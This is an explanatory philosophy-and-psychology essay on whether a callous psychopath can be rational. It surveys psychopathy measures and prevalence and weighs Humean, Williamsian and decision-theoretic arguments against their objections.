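# Whether a Psychopath Can Be Rational: Callous but Consistent Agents and the Evidence on Psychopathy and Irrationality

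## What psychopathy is, and what it means to call an agent rational

Psychopathy is a personality condition that combines callousness, manipulativeness and shallow emotion with impulsive and antisocial conduct. It comes in degrees. Courts and psychiatrists are interested in it because of the harm that people with the condition do. Philosophers are interested because someone with psychopathy seems at first to reason perfectly well and care about nobody else, and they have long disagreed about whether such a person could exist. Those who ground morality in reason tend to deny it, while those who ground morality in emotion tend to think it possible.

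A rational psychopath, as the term is used here, is an agent that gives other people's interests no weight in themselves and whose beliefs, preferences and intentions are consistent with one another. Such an agent can still often behave decently. A shopkeeper of this kind might treat customers well so that they come back, and keep promises because a good reputation brings in money, without caring about the customers' welfare for its own sake.

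The question is confusing because the word "psychopath" has several meanings. In ordinary talk it means a cold calculator, and in films, as Monique Wonderly points out in *Psychopathy, agency, and practical reason*, it often means a bloodthirsty sadist. The clinical diagnosis differs from both because clinicians score impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals, among other traits. Some people therefore get high scores partly because they act rashly and plan badly. Wonderly retells the psychologist Robert Hare's case of a man who stopped for beer on his way to a party and found that he had left his wallet at home. He didn't want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant.

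A coldly calculating person would not do that for a few beers. If researchers find that high scorers are imprudent, that result comes partly from how they chose their subjects.

### From Cleckley to Hare's checklist

The modern concept of psychopathy goes back to Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. Psychiatrists before him had used "psychopathic" for so many conditions that it hardly meant anything. Cleckley described 15 patients and drew 16 criteria from his cases. Noba, an online psychology textbook, sorts these into signs of apparent stability (charm, intelligence, no nervousness), deviant behaviour, and a lack of feeling for others. The signs of stability included an absence of delusions and irrational thinking, yet the behavioural criteria included poor judgement, failure to learn from experience and failure to follow any life plan.

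The puzzle about rationality was there from the start. Cleckley's patients reasoned clearly in conversation and could tell what would follow from an act, yet they stole or forged for tiny gains at a high risk of getting caught. He described some who held down careers, among them a businessman, a physician and a psychiatrist. He counted these as incomplete cases of the disorder, so the cold, calculating psychopath is a marginal figure in the book that the concept comes from.

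Hare built on Cleckley's work to create the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), published in 1991, which most researchers now treat as the standard measure. He developed it in prisons, and Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues note in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021) that criminality therefore counts for more in it than it did for Cleckley, who thought that many psychopaths never commit a crime. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 items as 0 (does not apply), 1 (applies somewhat) or 2 (applies fully), for a maximum of 40. North American users usually set the cutoff for psychopathy at 30, and many European users set it at 25. According to Wonderly, the average person scores about 4.

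According to *Psychopathy*, by Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan, eighteen of the items fall under two factors. Factor 1 covers the interpersonal and affective traits, and Factor 2 covers the lifestyle and antisocial traits. Each factor divides into two facets. The other two items, about sex and marriage, belong to neither factor. The table lists the items with the scores of two invented people.

| Facet (maximum score) | Items | Callous planner | Reckless offender |
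|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1, interpersonal (8) | Superficial charm; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; conning and manipulation | 8 | 2 |
| Factor 1, affective (8) | Lack of remorse; shallow affect; callousness and lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility | 8 | 5 |
| Factor 2, lifestyle (10) | Need for stimulation; parasitic lifestyle; lack of realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility | 4 | 10 |
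| Factor 2, antisocial (10) | Poor behavioural controls; early behavioural problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility | 6 | 10 |
| Neither factor (4) | Promiscuous sexual behaviour; many short-term marital relationships | 4 | 3 |
| Total (40) | | 30 | 30 |

Suppose the planner is a swindler. He lives off the people he deceives, bores easily, was in trouble from childhood and has convictions of several kinds. He scores zero for impulsivity, irresponsibility, lack of goals and poor self-control. The offender gets full marks for all four. He loses jobs, gets into fights and breaks the terms of his release, but he has little charm and feels some remorse afterwards. Both men reach the North American cut-off exactly, so a study that sorts people by total score would put them in the same group.

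The planner scores exactly 30. Factor 1 and the two unattached items add up to at most 20 points, so reaching 30 requires at least 10 of the 20 points on Factor 2. A thoroughly callous person with an orderly life and no history of trouble would score at most 20, which is below even the European cutoff. Real prisoners also tend to resemble the offender, scoring relatively higher on Factor 2 than on Factor 1. *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* (Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 811 men averaged 12.4 out of 20 on Factor 2 and 7.6 out of 16 on Factor 1.

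The triarchic model, a newer scheme that the psychologist Christopher Patrick and his colleagues introduced to reconcile rival accounts, divides psychopathy more cleanly into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Boldness is social dominance, emotional resilience and fearlessness. Meanness is callousness, selfishness and a readiness to exploit people, which theorists trace to a low capacity for affiliation, according to *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits*. Disinhibition is trouble with impulse control, and *Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning* places poor foresight and failure to plan under disinhibition rather than meanness. The best human candidate for a rational psychopath would then be someone high in meanness and low in disinhibition, whether bold or timid. A high total on a scale that adds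 the parts together is poor evidence that someone fits this description.

### Antisocial personality disorder and sadism

The DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, has no separate diagnosis of psychopathy. Its fifth edition treats psychopathy as another name for antisocial personality disorder. Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026), in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, say this is wrong, because many people meet the criteria for the disorder without being high in psychopathic traits, and a small minority are high in the traits without meeting the criteria. They conservatively estimate that a third of people with the disorder are high in psychopathic traits.

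*Clinicians' Assessment of Antisocial Personality Disorder (ASPD)* lists seven criteria for the disorder: failure to conform, deceitfulness, impulsivity, aggressiveness, reckless disregard, irresponsibility and lack of remorse. Only deceitfulness and lack of remorse have close counterparts in Factor 1. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* estimates that between 50 and 66% of male prisoners meet the criteria, several times the share who count as psychopathic. Findings about prisoners with antisocial personality disorder are therefore mostly about people like the reckless offender, and we can learn little about callousness from them.

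Sadism differs from callousness because a sadist takes pleasure in other people's suffering. A kind person counts someone else's pain as a reason against doing something, a sadist counts it as a reason in favor, and a purely callous person gives it no weight.

The measured correlation between psychopathy and sadism varies a lot between studies. Quinapanta-Castro, Suárez López and colleagues (2026), in *Psychopathy and Sadism*, report a pooled correlation of 0.24, meaning the traits share about 6% of their variance. But their review also covers a study of 1,076 German students in which the correlation, after correction for measurement error, was between 0.94 and 0.98. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes researchers who found that a one-trait model fitted their questionnaire data as well as a two-trait model, and who preferred the one-trait model because it was simpler. By contrast,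 *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* cites work in which sadism was the only one of four "dark" traits that independently predicted who would put in effort to hurt an innocent person. Questionnaires may simply be bad at distinguishing cruelty from indifference, but the two agents want different things whatever the correlation is.

### How common it is, and whom researchers study

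Rodriguez and colleagues give the usual estimates of how common psychopathy is, under 1% of the general population and 15 to 25% of prisoners. Chinchilla and colleagues cite a British study in which the 0.7% of the population classed as psychopathic accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years.

These estimates depend on the instrument used. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples, totaling 11,497 adults, and found a prevalence of 4.5%, with single samples ranging from 0 to 21%. Prevalence was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R or one of its versions and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments. Among prisoners, they put prevalence at 10 to 12% for women and 15 to 25% for men. The choice of cut-off matters just as much. *Comparison between the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality* reports that, in one sample of Spanish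 inmates, 39% were psychopathic at a cut-off of 25 and 14% at a cut-off of 30.

In the pooled data, the rate of psychopathy in organisations was 12.9%, which gives some support to the popular idea that offices are full of psychopaths. But that figure comes from three studies with 668 people in total, and two of the three used self-report questionnaires.

Most of the detailed research comes from prisons, so it covers people who were caught. Some researchers have proposed that there are "successful" psychopaths, whose better-than-average reasoning and self-control keep them out of institutions. If such people exist, prison samples leave out the best candidates for rational psychopaths. Studies of the general public are also limited, because they often rely on self-report. As Green says in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong* (2026), that means relying on people with a reputation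 for lying to describe their own characters, which they may not see clearly.

The two kinds of measure can even give opposite results. Jurjako and colleagues describe a 2015 study of offenders that measured interpersonal and affective traits with both the PCL-R and the nearest equivalent on a questionnaire. The two sets of scores had opposite correlations with the same battery of mental tests.

### Whether psychopathy is one thing

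There is a respectable statistical case that psychopathy is a single broad dimension. *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure* presents the interpersonal, affective, lifestyle and antisocial traits as four correlated parts of that dimension, and cites evidence that this structure holds across different tests and kinds of sample.

Although the two factors are correlated, a person can score high on Factor 1 and low on Factor 2, or the reverse. The factors also relate differently to other measures. Among the prisoners Rodriguez and colleagues studied, interpersonal traits went with slightly better scores on some tests of executive functions (the mental abilities people use to plan, hold back responses, switch between tasks and keep information in mind), while antisocial traits went with worse scores. Researchers also distinguish psychopaths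 with low anxiety from those with high anxiety, and they disagree about whether crime is a core part of the condition or one of its results.

In the journal issue that Jurjako and colleagues edited, the psychologist David Cooke counts at least a dozen clinical descriptions of psychopathy. He thinks the success of the PCL-R has made things worse, because researchers and clinicians now confuse the score with the condition, as if an IQ score were intelligence itself. When a study produces an odd result, researchers cannot tell whether it reflects psychopathy or the checklist.

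In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, goes much further and argues that courts and prisons rely on a diagnosis with very little scientific support. In an essay that The Common Reader quotes in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (2026), he writes that experiments have refuted or failed to support nearly every claim about psychopathy. Green, a forensic psychologist who disagrees with him, concedes much of the evidence. She cites a review of 66 studies and 5,711 people in which 89% of the tests did not show that people with psychopathic traits had less empathy than others.

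Green argues that the tests are too narrow. Many of them measure whether a person can recognise an emotion in a face or voice, and a person can recognise distress without minding it. That seems right, and a rational psychopath, who by definition doesn't mind, might be excellent at reading faces. Green also suggests that people with psychopathy may have ordinary empathy and switch it off when it suits them, but it is hard to think of a laboratory result that would contradict this.

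If Larsen is right, "Are psychopaths rational?" has no good answer, because people labeled psychopaths have too little in common. We could still ask whether unusually callous people are rational. That is the better question anyway, because much of a PCL-R total can come from recklessness rather than callousness.

### What "rational" means

The word "rational" is no clearer, since philosophers use it in several senses, and a person can be rational in some of them but not others.

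Instrumental rationality is the narrowest. An agent has it if it intends the available means that it believes necessary to its ends. Heidi Maibom, a philosopher who argues that psychopaths fall short here, used a longer list of requirements in 2005, which Jurjako and Malatesti (2016) reproduce in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy*. On this list, whoever wills an end must also:

- will the necessary means that lie in their power;
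- will some means sufficient for the end;
- make such means available if they aren't available yet;
- keep the various intentions involved consistent with one another;
- keep the foreseeable results of acting on them consistent with the underlying intention.

Whether someone is instrumentally irrational depends heavily on which means count as available to him. Jurjako and Malatesti argue that failure at a task does not prove irrationality, because the fault may lie outside the agent's reasoning. Someone who shoots at a friend's attacker and hits the friend intended a sensible means but was unlucky. A means also isn't available to a person just because a normal person would have noticed it. A blind man who picks apples by taste and ignores their colour is acting rationally given his abilities. A bad score on a task is therefore not enough to establish instrumental irrationality, which requires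 that the person was aware of the means, kept the end, and still did not intend the means.

Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions, whatever they are about, so it doesn't rule out strange or nasty goals. It includes instrumental rationality and adds other requirements, such as not holding contradictory beliefs. Psychologists often measure rationality against the axioms of decision theory, which are structural requirements. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

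Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are. If some things are worth caring about whether or not one does, a perfectly coherent agent can still be substantively irrational by failing to care about them. Prudence is giving due weight to one's own future interests.

Everyday cases show how these can fail separately:

- *Instrumental rationality.* A man intends to see a film tonight and believes that he has to book. He neither books nor drops the plan. An evening at home would be just as good for him, so he has missed no weighty reason and done his future no harm. His intention and his inaction simply don't fit together. (Strictly this is a structural failure too, since the one kind includes the other.)
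- *Structural rationality.* A woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. She always takes the steps needed to get the drink she has settled on, and none of the three is better for her than the others. Her preferences still run in a circle.
- *Substantive rationality.* The secretary of a chess club picks its new treasurer for his pleasant surname. She knows that the other candidate keeps better accounts, cares more about the surname, and will suffer nothing for her choice. She is consistent, and she has treated something as a reason that isn't one.
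- *Prudence.* A man of thirty spends everything he earns. He knows that he will be poor at seventy and does not care now what happens to him then. His preferences are consistent and he acts on them efficiently.

The spender is a harder case than the other three. If a person's reasons all come from what he wants now, the spender fails only in prudence. If his old age gives him reasons regardless of what he wants now, he also fails substantively. The rational psychopath raises the same problem about other people instead of a future self. Ignoring a stranger's pain may be a mistake like the secretary's, or it may be horrible without being a mistake in reasoning at all.

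We can tell little about whether Hare's beer robber was rational from the robbery or the attendant's injuries alone. If he wanted to stay out of prison more than he wanted to save himself a walk, and knew the risk, he acted against his own preferences and was structurally irrational. If he did not care about the next ten years, he was coherent but very imprudent. If he never thought about the police, he may have reasoned correctly from a very poor picture of his situation.

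That leaves two questions, which people often confuse. The first is whether a rational psychopath is possible, which depends on what rationality requires. Coherence alone might commit an agent to caring about others. If it doesn't, there may still be reasons to care that an indifferent agent is mistaken about. The second question is whether actual people with psychopathy are rational, in which of these senses, and compared with whom, given that nobody is perfectly coherent. Interviews, experiments and life histories can help answer the second question.

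One well-documented person who was wholly callous and wholly coherent would show that the combination is possible, but even a thousand callous, incoherent prisoners would not show that it is impossible, because their incoherence might have nothing to do with their callousness.

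## The case that a callous agent can be fully rational

Philosophers who think a psychopath can be rational mostly follow the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume held that people can use reasoning to learn what is true and how to get what they want, but that reasoning alone can't make them want anything. If he was right, someone who doesn't care about other people may lack a feeling without having made any mistake in reasoning.

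### Hume on reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. One concerns relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and the other concerns what causes what. He argues that neither kind moves anyone who doesn't already want something. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he cared nothing for debts or trade, knowing the total wouldn't move him to act.

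Hume infers that reason can't oppose a desire either, because only an opposing motive can hold a desire back, and reason alone can't produce one. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By "passions" he means desires and emotions of every sort, including calm ones such as kindness to children. He thinks people mistake the calm ones for reason because they hardly feel them.

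Hume also argues, less convincingly, that a passion can't conflict with the truth because it doesn't represent anything, whereas a belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to anything else than his being thirsty or over five foot tall does. But people are normally angry at someone about something. A modern Humean would do better to say only that a desire doesn't describe how things are, and so can't describe them wrongly.

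Hume allows only two ways for a passion to be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or it may lead someone to choose means that won't work because he is wrong about causes and effects. Even then, the fault strictly lies in the belief. A passion that involves neither mistake isn't contrary to reason. Hume says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He says the same of choosing his own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, an example quoted less often, and of knowingly preferring a smaller good to a greater one.

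Hume's view is more permissive than most of his modern followers want. A man who intends to see a film, knows he has to book a ticket and doesn't book one has made no false judgement, so it is hard to see how Hume could call him irrational. Modern Humeans usually add that an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions have to fit together, but they keep the claim that reason doesn't choose anyone's ultimate ends.

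### The sensible knave

In his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume describes a callous person whom one might actually meet, the "sensible knave". Pigden quotes the main passages in *A 'Sensible Knave'?*. The knave is intelligent and selfish, and the thought of villainy doesn't put him off. He agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, and he generally follows it but profits from the exceptions. He knows that society would collapse if everybody stole, but also that his stealing alone won't cause this.

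Suppose a swindle would bring a sensible knave £100 if it worked and cost him £5,000 in lost trade if it were discovered. Cheating pays on average only if his chance of getting caught is below about 2%. He would therefore be honest nearly all the time, and his neighbours would have trouble telling him apart from a good man.

Hume admits that it is "a little difficult" to find an answer that would satisfy the knave. He does say that knaves get overconfident, give in to a temptation too big to hide, and permanently lose everyone's trust, and that honest people need a clear conscience to be happy. Pigden finds neither point convincing, because careful knaves can avoid these mistakes and the remark about conscience is close to a tautology about people who already care about honesty.

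Pigden thinks Hume understated the problem. Hume supposed that only dishonesty over property could benefit a person, because other vices soon ruin a person's reputation. Pigden thinks Jane Austen understood the problem better. Her Mr Elliot, in *Persuasion*, is ungrateful, greedy and two-faced, yet he does well and is reasonably happy. Charm and rank protect people like him, as long as they treat their equals decently and exploit only their inferiors. Austen's novels make it easy to see how callousness could benefit someone, though they aren't evidence of how often it does.

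None of this worried Hume much. He thought that most people have the feelings the knave lacks, and that people designing a constitution should guard against those who don't by assuming everyone is a knave. His contemporaries were more worried, because they expected a moral philosopher to prove that virtue is rational.

### Williams's deliberative route

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave Hume's position its most influential modern form in *Internal and external reasons*. He distinguished internal reasons, which depend on something the agent already cares about, from external reasons, which would apply to the agent whatever he cared about. Williams doubted that there are any external reasons.

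Williams calls everything that motivates a person their "subjective motivational set", or S. It includes desires, loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to value things, and it needn't be selfish. As he later put it, someone has a reason to do a thing only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to doing it from their existing S.

Take a callous landlord whose tenant has no heating. To find out what he has reason to do, Williams would have us go roughly as follows:

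1. Start with what the landlord cares about, which is rent, a quiet life and his standing at the golf club.
2. Take out whatever rests on false beliefs. Williams's own example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he takes for gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he hasn't. Likewise, the landlord may want to ignore the tenant's letters only because he wrongly believes that she can't take him to court.
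3. Add facts that he doesn't know and that bear closely on what he wants. One of the pipes is about to freeze and burst.
4. Work out how best to satisfy what is left. This includes finding means to ends, but also finding the cheapest or most pleasant means, fitting several aims together by doing one before another, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and turning a vague aim into a definite plan.
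5. Imagine the results concretely. People sometimes lose a desire when they picture what satisfying it would be like, and sometimes gain a new one.

This landlord has a reason to mend the boiler, because a burst pipe would cost him more than the repair. Suppose instead that the repair would be a pure loss to him. He still has a reason to do it if picturing the tenant in her cold flat makes him feel some sympathy. But if he could reason without error at every step and still not mind at all that she is cold, then on Williams's view he has no reason to mend the boiler.

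Williams's argument for stopping there is about explanation. If something is a reason for a person to act, it must be possible for him to act for that reason. But a fact with no connection to anything that motivates him can't explain what he does. His believing that the fact is a reason might explain his action, but a person who believes that is already motivated. To reach that belief by reasoning correctly, he would have to get to a new motive from existing motives that, by assumption, don't lead to it, and Williams sees no way to do this.

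Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a young man in a Henry James story whose family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. It is easy to agree that the family's reason isn't a reason for Owen, but much harder to accept the same conclusion about the landlord and the boiler. Williams thinks we can still call the landlord cruel, selfish or inconsiderate. But he calls it "bluff" to add that the landlord is irrational while admitting that nothing the landlord cares about supports the charge. He says that egoists' trouble isn't typically irrationality.

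Williams leaves the limits of deliberation vague on purpose. He says there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, so it is hard to be certain that any particular person could not reason his way to caring. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* identifies the idea of a sound deliberative route as a promising target for criticism, because a fault there would refute the doctrine on its own terms. Complaints that the doctrine is wrong about some villain convince only people who share the intuition. Philosophers also disagree about what Williams's argument was. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* lists weaknesses in four versions of the standard reading and suggests that most readers have misunderstood him.

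Williams also warns that we seldom know that someone lacks a motive. When a sick man insists that he has no interest in his health, we may still say that he has a reason to take his medicine, because we think that at some level he must want to get well. People who say that a callous man has a reason to stop may be making the same hopeful guess about him. We can stipulate in a thought experiment that the guess is wrong, but somebody would have to find out whether it is wrong about a real person diagnosed with psychopathy.

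### Caligula and other coherent eccentrics

Hume's knave wants money, and the landlord wants a quiet life. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a more extreme agent, an "ideally coherent Caligula" who aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. He is named after the Roman emperor with a reputation for sadism, and he appears in *Morality as consistency in living* (Gibbard 1999), which discusses Christine Korsgaard's attempt to ground morality in practical reason. His aims are consistent and he gets no facts wrong. We can add that he understands exactly how his victims feel, since that is what he enjoys.

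Sharon Street, another American philosopher, defends such characters, whom she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics", in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. On her view, a person's reasons depend on what he happens to value and on what follows from that. If Caligula's values and the facts support torture, then he has most reason to torture.

Part of Street's defence is to describe an eccentric in enough detail that he stops seeming irrational. Her paper's title refers to a character invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Street imagines a version of him called Indy, who feels detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. Because Tuesday's pain doesn't distress Indy when it comes, it seems sensible for him to ignore it in advance.

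Richard Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Street has changed the case. Suppose Indy must choose between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences. He can suffer intensely on Tuesday, after the operators have convinced him that it is Wednesday so that his detachment doesn't set in, or suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses the Wednesday session, he was never indifferent to Tuesdays as such, only to pain that doesn't bother him. If he chooses the Tuesday session, he seems as irrational as he did in the original case.

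Chappell seems right about this, and his objection helps to explain why Caligula is a harder case for Street than Indy is. Details about Indy's mind can make his own pain less bad, but the pain Caligula causes is his victims', and no details about his mind will make it less bad for them. If we feel that Caligula is getting something wrong, describing him more fully won't explain that feeling away.

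Street needs a different reply for Caligula. A reader called Angra Mainyu describes one in a comment on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), which is to separate strictly moral reasons from what a person has reason to do overall. Caligula could then act monstrously without having, overall, any reason to stop. The commenter adds that Caligula would plausibly not be a good man whatever anybody's attitudes were, so some moral truths would not depend on our attitudes, even though truths about reasons do. The commenter is not sure that this is a problem. This position is consistent, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped that proving an act wrong would give the agent a reason not to do it.

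The blogger exapologist prefers to tie reasons to a species. On this view, evolution gave human beings certain fundamental values, and these values give every human reasons. A human Caligula might then have reasons against torture that a Martian Caligula would lack. But if the human Caligula doesn't share those values, it is unclear why other people's values should give him a reason. A Humean who starts from each agent's own values would say they don't.

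### Preferences, axioms and money pumps

Decision theorists have a more exact version of the idea that reason doesn't choose ends. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents who choose between gambles. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The axioms are:

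- *Completeness.* Given any A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B, or ranks them equally.
- *Transitivity.* If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it ranks equally with B.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both gambles. The same goes for any other chance above zero.

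The outcomes A, B and C can be anything. The axioms rule out certain combinations of preferences, but no single preference between two outcomes. Someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, as in Hume's example, can satisfy the axioms so long as their other preferences are consistent with that one.

To see how this applies to callousness, suppose that an agent's utility is

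U = x + w × y

where x is its own payoff, y is another person's payoff, and w is the weight that it gives to the other person. An agent with w = 1 counts the other's payoff as equal to its own. With w = 0 it doesn't count the other's payoff at all, and with w = −1 it counts the other's loss as its own gain. Here is how the three agents would rate the same three options:

| Option | Own payoff (x) | Other's payoff (y) | U if w = 1 | U if w = 0 | U if w = −1 |
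|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Harm | 7 | −8 | −1 | 7 | 15 |

The kind agent shares, the indifferent agent keeps, and the cruel agent gives up 3 of its own payoff to make the other person lose 8. All three rankings are complete and transitive because each agent ranks its options by a number, and numbers can always be ordered from lowest to highest. If the options are risky, each agent ranks them by their average U, so its ranking also satisfies continuity and independence.

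(One choice tells us little about w, incidentally. Any agent with w between −3/8 and 2/3 would pick Keep, so it could be mildly kind, indifferent or mildly spiteful.)

Philosophers often argue for transitivity with a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain. Suppose a generous woman called Nora has circular preferences. She would rather fund the hospice than the school, the school than the shelter, and the shelter than the hospice. She holds a £100 voucher made out to the hospice. A dealer offers to swap it for a shelter voucher for a £1 fee, and she accepts. She then pays £1 to swap that for a school voucher, and another £1 to swap the school voucher for a hospice one. Nora now has the same voucher she started with but is £3 poorer. Thirty rounds would cost her £90 that she could have given to charity.

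Nobody can do this to the agent with w = 0. Suppose fees come out of its own payoff. It will pay a fee c to swap A for B only if U(B) − c is greater than U(A), so every swap it accepts raises its U. But a series of swaps that brought it back to the option it started with would leave it with that option minus the fees, which lowers its U. It must therefore refuse at least one swap in any such series. The proof works for any value of w, so it covers cruel agents as well as kind ones.

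Money pumps aren't a perfect test of rationality. Nora might see the dealer's plan and refuse the first trade. Her losses may also show only that circular preferences lose money, not that they are irrational. Completeness is a doubtful requirement too. In *Take the Sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare (not the Hare of the psychopathy checklist) discusses people who have no preference between two items and still have none after one of them gets slightly better. A woman torn between two careers may stay torn when one employer offers another £100 a year, and it seems harsh to call her irrational. But these doubts don't hurt the Humean, because if the axioms are too strict, the callous agent has met a higher standard than rationality requires.

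### Whether coherence is enough

The argument from the axioms comes to this:

1. An agent is fully rational if its beliefs fit its evidence, its preferences satisfy the axioms, and it acts on those beliefs and preferences.
2. An agent with w = 0 can do all of this.
3. So an agent with w = 0 can be fully rational.

The mathematics shows that a callous agent can satisfy the axioms, so the dispute is about the first premise. Consistent beliefs can still be irrational. A man could consistently believe that the earth is flat and that every photograph of it from space is a forgery, but we would call him irrational because he ignores the evidence. Parfit and T. M. Scanlon think that a callous agent can similarly fail to respond to reasons. Humeans answer that preferences, unlike beliefs, aren't supposed to match the world, so they can't be mistaken. Their opponents reject this, and the axioms can't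 settle who is right.

Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, poses a dilemma for anyone who calls amoral people irrational. If "irrational" means bad at pursuing one's own ends, then some amoralists are not irrational, given what research has found about their intelligence. If it means having the wrong ends, the charge relies on reasons unrelated to the agent's own goals and values, and Zavaliy thinks nobody has made good sense of such reasons. He draws partly on the case of the serial murderer Ted Bundy, who gave a rather sophisticated justification of his crimes.

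The half of the dilemma about ends is a version of Williams's argument and is about as strong. The half about intelligence is weaker, because an intelligent person can still fail to take the means to his ends, and a murderer who can justify himself fluently may not live by the justification. Bundy's reasoning shows that an extremely callous person can argue articulately, but not that such a person can be fully coherent.

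John Broome raised a problem from inside decision theory in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993). Nora could deny that her preferences run in a circle if she treats funding the hospice over the shelter as a different outcome from funding the hospice over the school. If everyone may draw distinctions this fine, the transitivity axiom rules nothing out. But forbidding them seems to imply that some differences aren't worth caring about, which is the kind of judgement that Humeans say reason can't make.

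A Humean can reply that whether Nora's preferences are consistent depends on her own attitudes. They are odd but consistent if she really does care about what she turned down, and inconsistent if she made the distinction up to win the argument. That seems fair, though it makes coherence easier to achieve and so less impressive. The callous agent doesn't need such a distinction, since it ranks outcomes only by its own payoff.

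Humeans can also ask which values of w are rational if w = 0 is not. Very few people give strangers a weight of 1. If reason only requires w to be above zero, then an agent with w = 0.0001 meets the requirement, even though it would let a stranger lose £9,999 rather than lose £1 itself. If reason requires more, we need to know roughly how much more and why. This doesn't refute the view that indifference is irrational, because many genuine requirements have vague boundaries. But it does suggest that a ban on indifference alone wouldn't give moralists much of what they want.

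### Whether more thought or information would make the agent care

Under the formula, facts about how an action affects other people can't change an indifferent agent's choice. If the agent learns that the other person would lose 8,000 from Harm instead of 8, it still multiplies that loss by a w of zero. But vivid knowledge might change w itself, which is the possibility raised in the last step of the landlord's deliberation.

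Vivid awareness of suffering often makes ordinary people care, which is why charities use photographs. Humeans reply that making someone care doesn't show that he was mistaken before, since two glasses of wine might also make a callous landlord feel for his tenant. People who see a great deal of suffering sometimes become hardened to it, and nobody concludes that they were mistaken to care before.

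Some philosophers argue that fully grasping another person's suffering requires representing it from the inside, as one would feel it, and that nobody can do this without being against the suffering. If they are right, Gibbard's Caligula is impossible, because he couldn't both fully understand his victims' suffering and enjoy it. A Humean might reply that an agent can hate having the painful image in its own head and still not care about the person who is suffering. The easiest way for the agent to relieve its discomfort would be to think about something else. These philosophers would also need a separate argument that rationality requires such demanding understanding, since the knave can predict people's behavior without it.

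Deliberation could also lead an agent to change its w for more selfish reasons. Suppose that decent people can spot those who really care and offer them better jobs and marriages. An agent with w = 0 might then have good reason to take a pill that raised its w, if such a pill existed. The agent would become kind, but it would have taken the pill for its own payoff, so the case doesn't show that its earlier indifference was a mistake.

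### Whether anyone's ends could be that strange

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to think that there are limits on what an agent could want. We infer other people's beliefs and desires from what they say and do, and Davidson thought we can do this only by assuming that they are mostly consistent, are mostly right about the world, and mostly want things we can see some good in. If a man appears to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger, we have most likely misread him. Perhaps he doesn't believe that the world is at stake.

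This is a problem for Hume's more fantastic examples, but much less of one for the callous agent. The knave wants money, comfort and safety like everybody else, and is unusual only in what he doesn't want. Readers of *Persuasion* have no trouble interpreting Mr Elliot. Caligula is stranger, but he too eats, plots and fears assassins, and most of us know enough about spite to understand his actions. Davidson's principle requires agreement on the whole, which allows for a few exceptions, even repugnant ones.

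A Humean could even accept Davidson's view, which implies that no creature can have ends so alien that no interpreter could ever identify them. That would make a creature with such ends impossible, but it wouldn't show that having them is irrational.

### Indifference, selfishness and cruelty

The Humean argument applies to indifferent, selfish and cruel agents alike, because it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. People find the argument much easier to accept for some of these agents than for others.

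An indifferent agent needn't be selfish. A mathematician might ruin her health to prove a theorem, with no thought for anyone else's welfare or her own comfort. In the formula, x would stand for progress on the theorem. Cruelty isn't a kind of selfishness either, as Hume saw. In the *Treatise*, he says that when someone injures him, he often wants that person to suffer, apart from any advantage to himself. In the second *Enquiry*, he adds that people can pursue revenge so eagerly that they knowingly neglect their own ease, interest and safety. The cruel agent in the table likewise gives up 3 to inflict a loss of 8.

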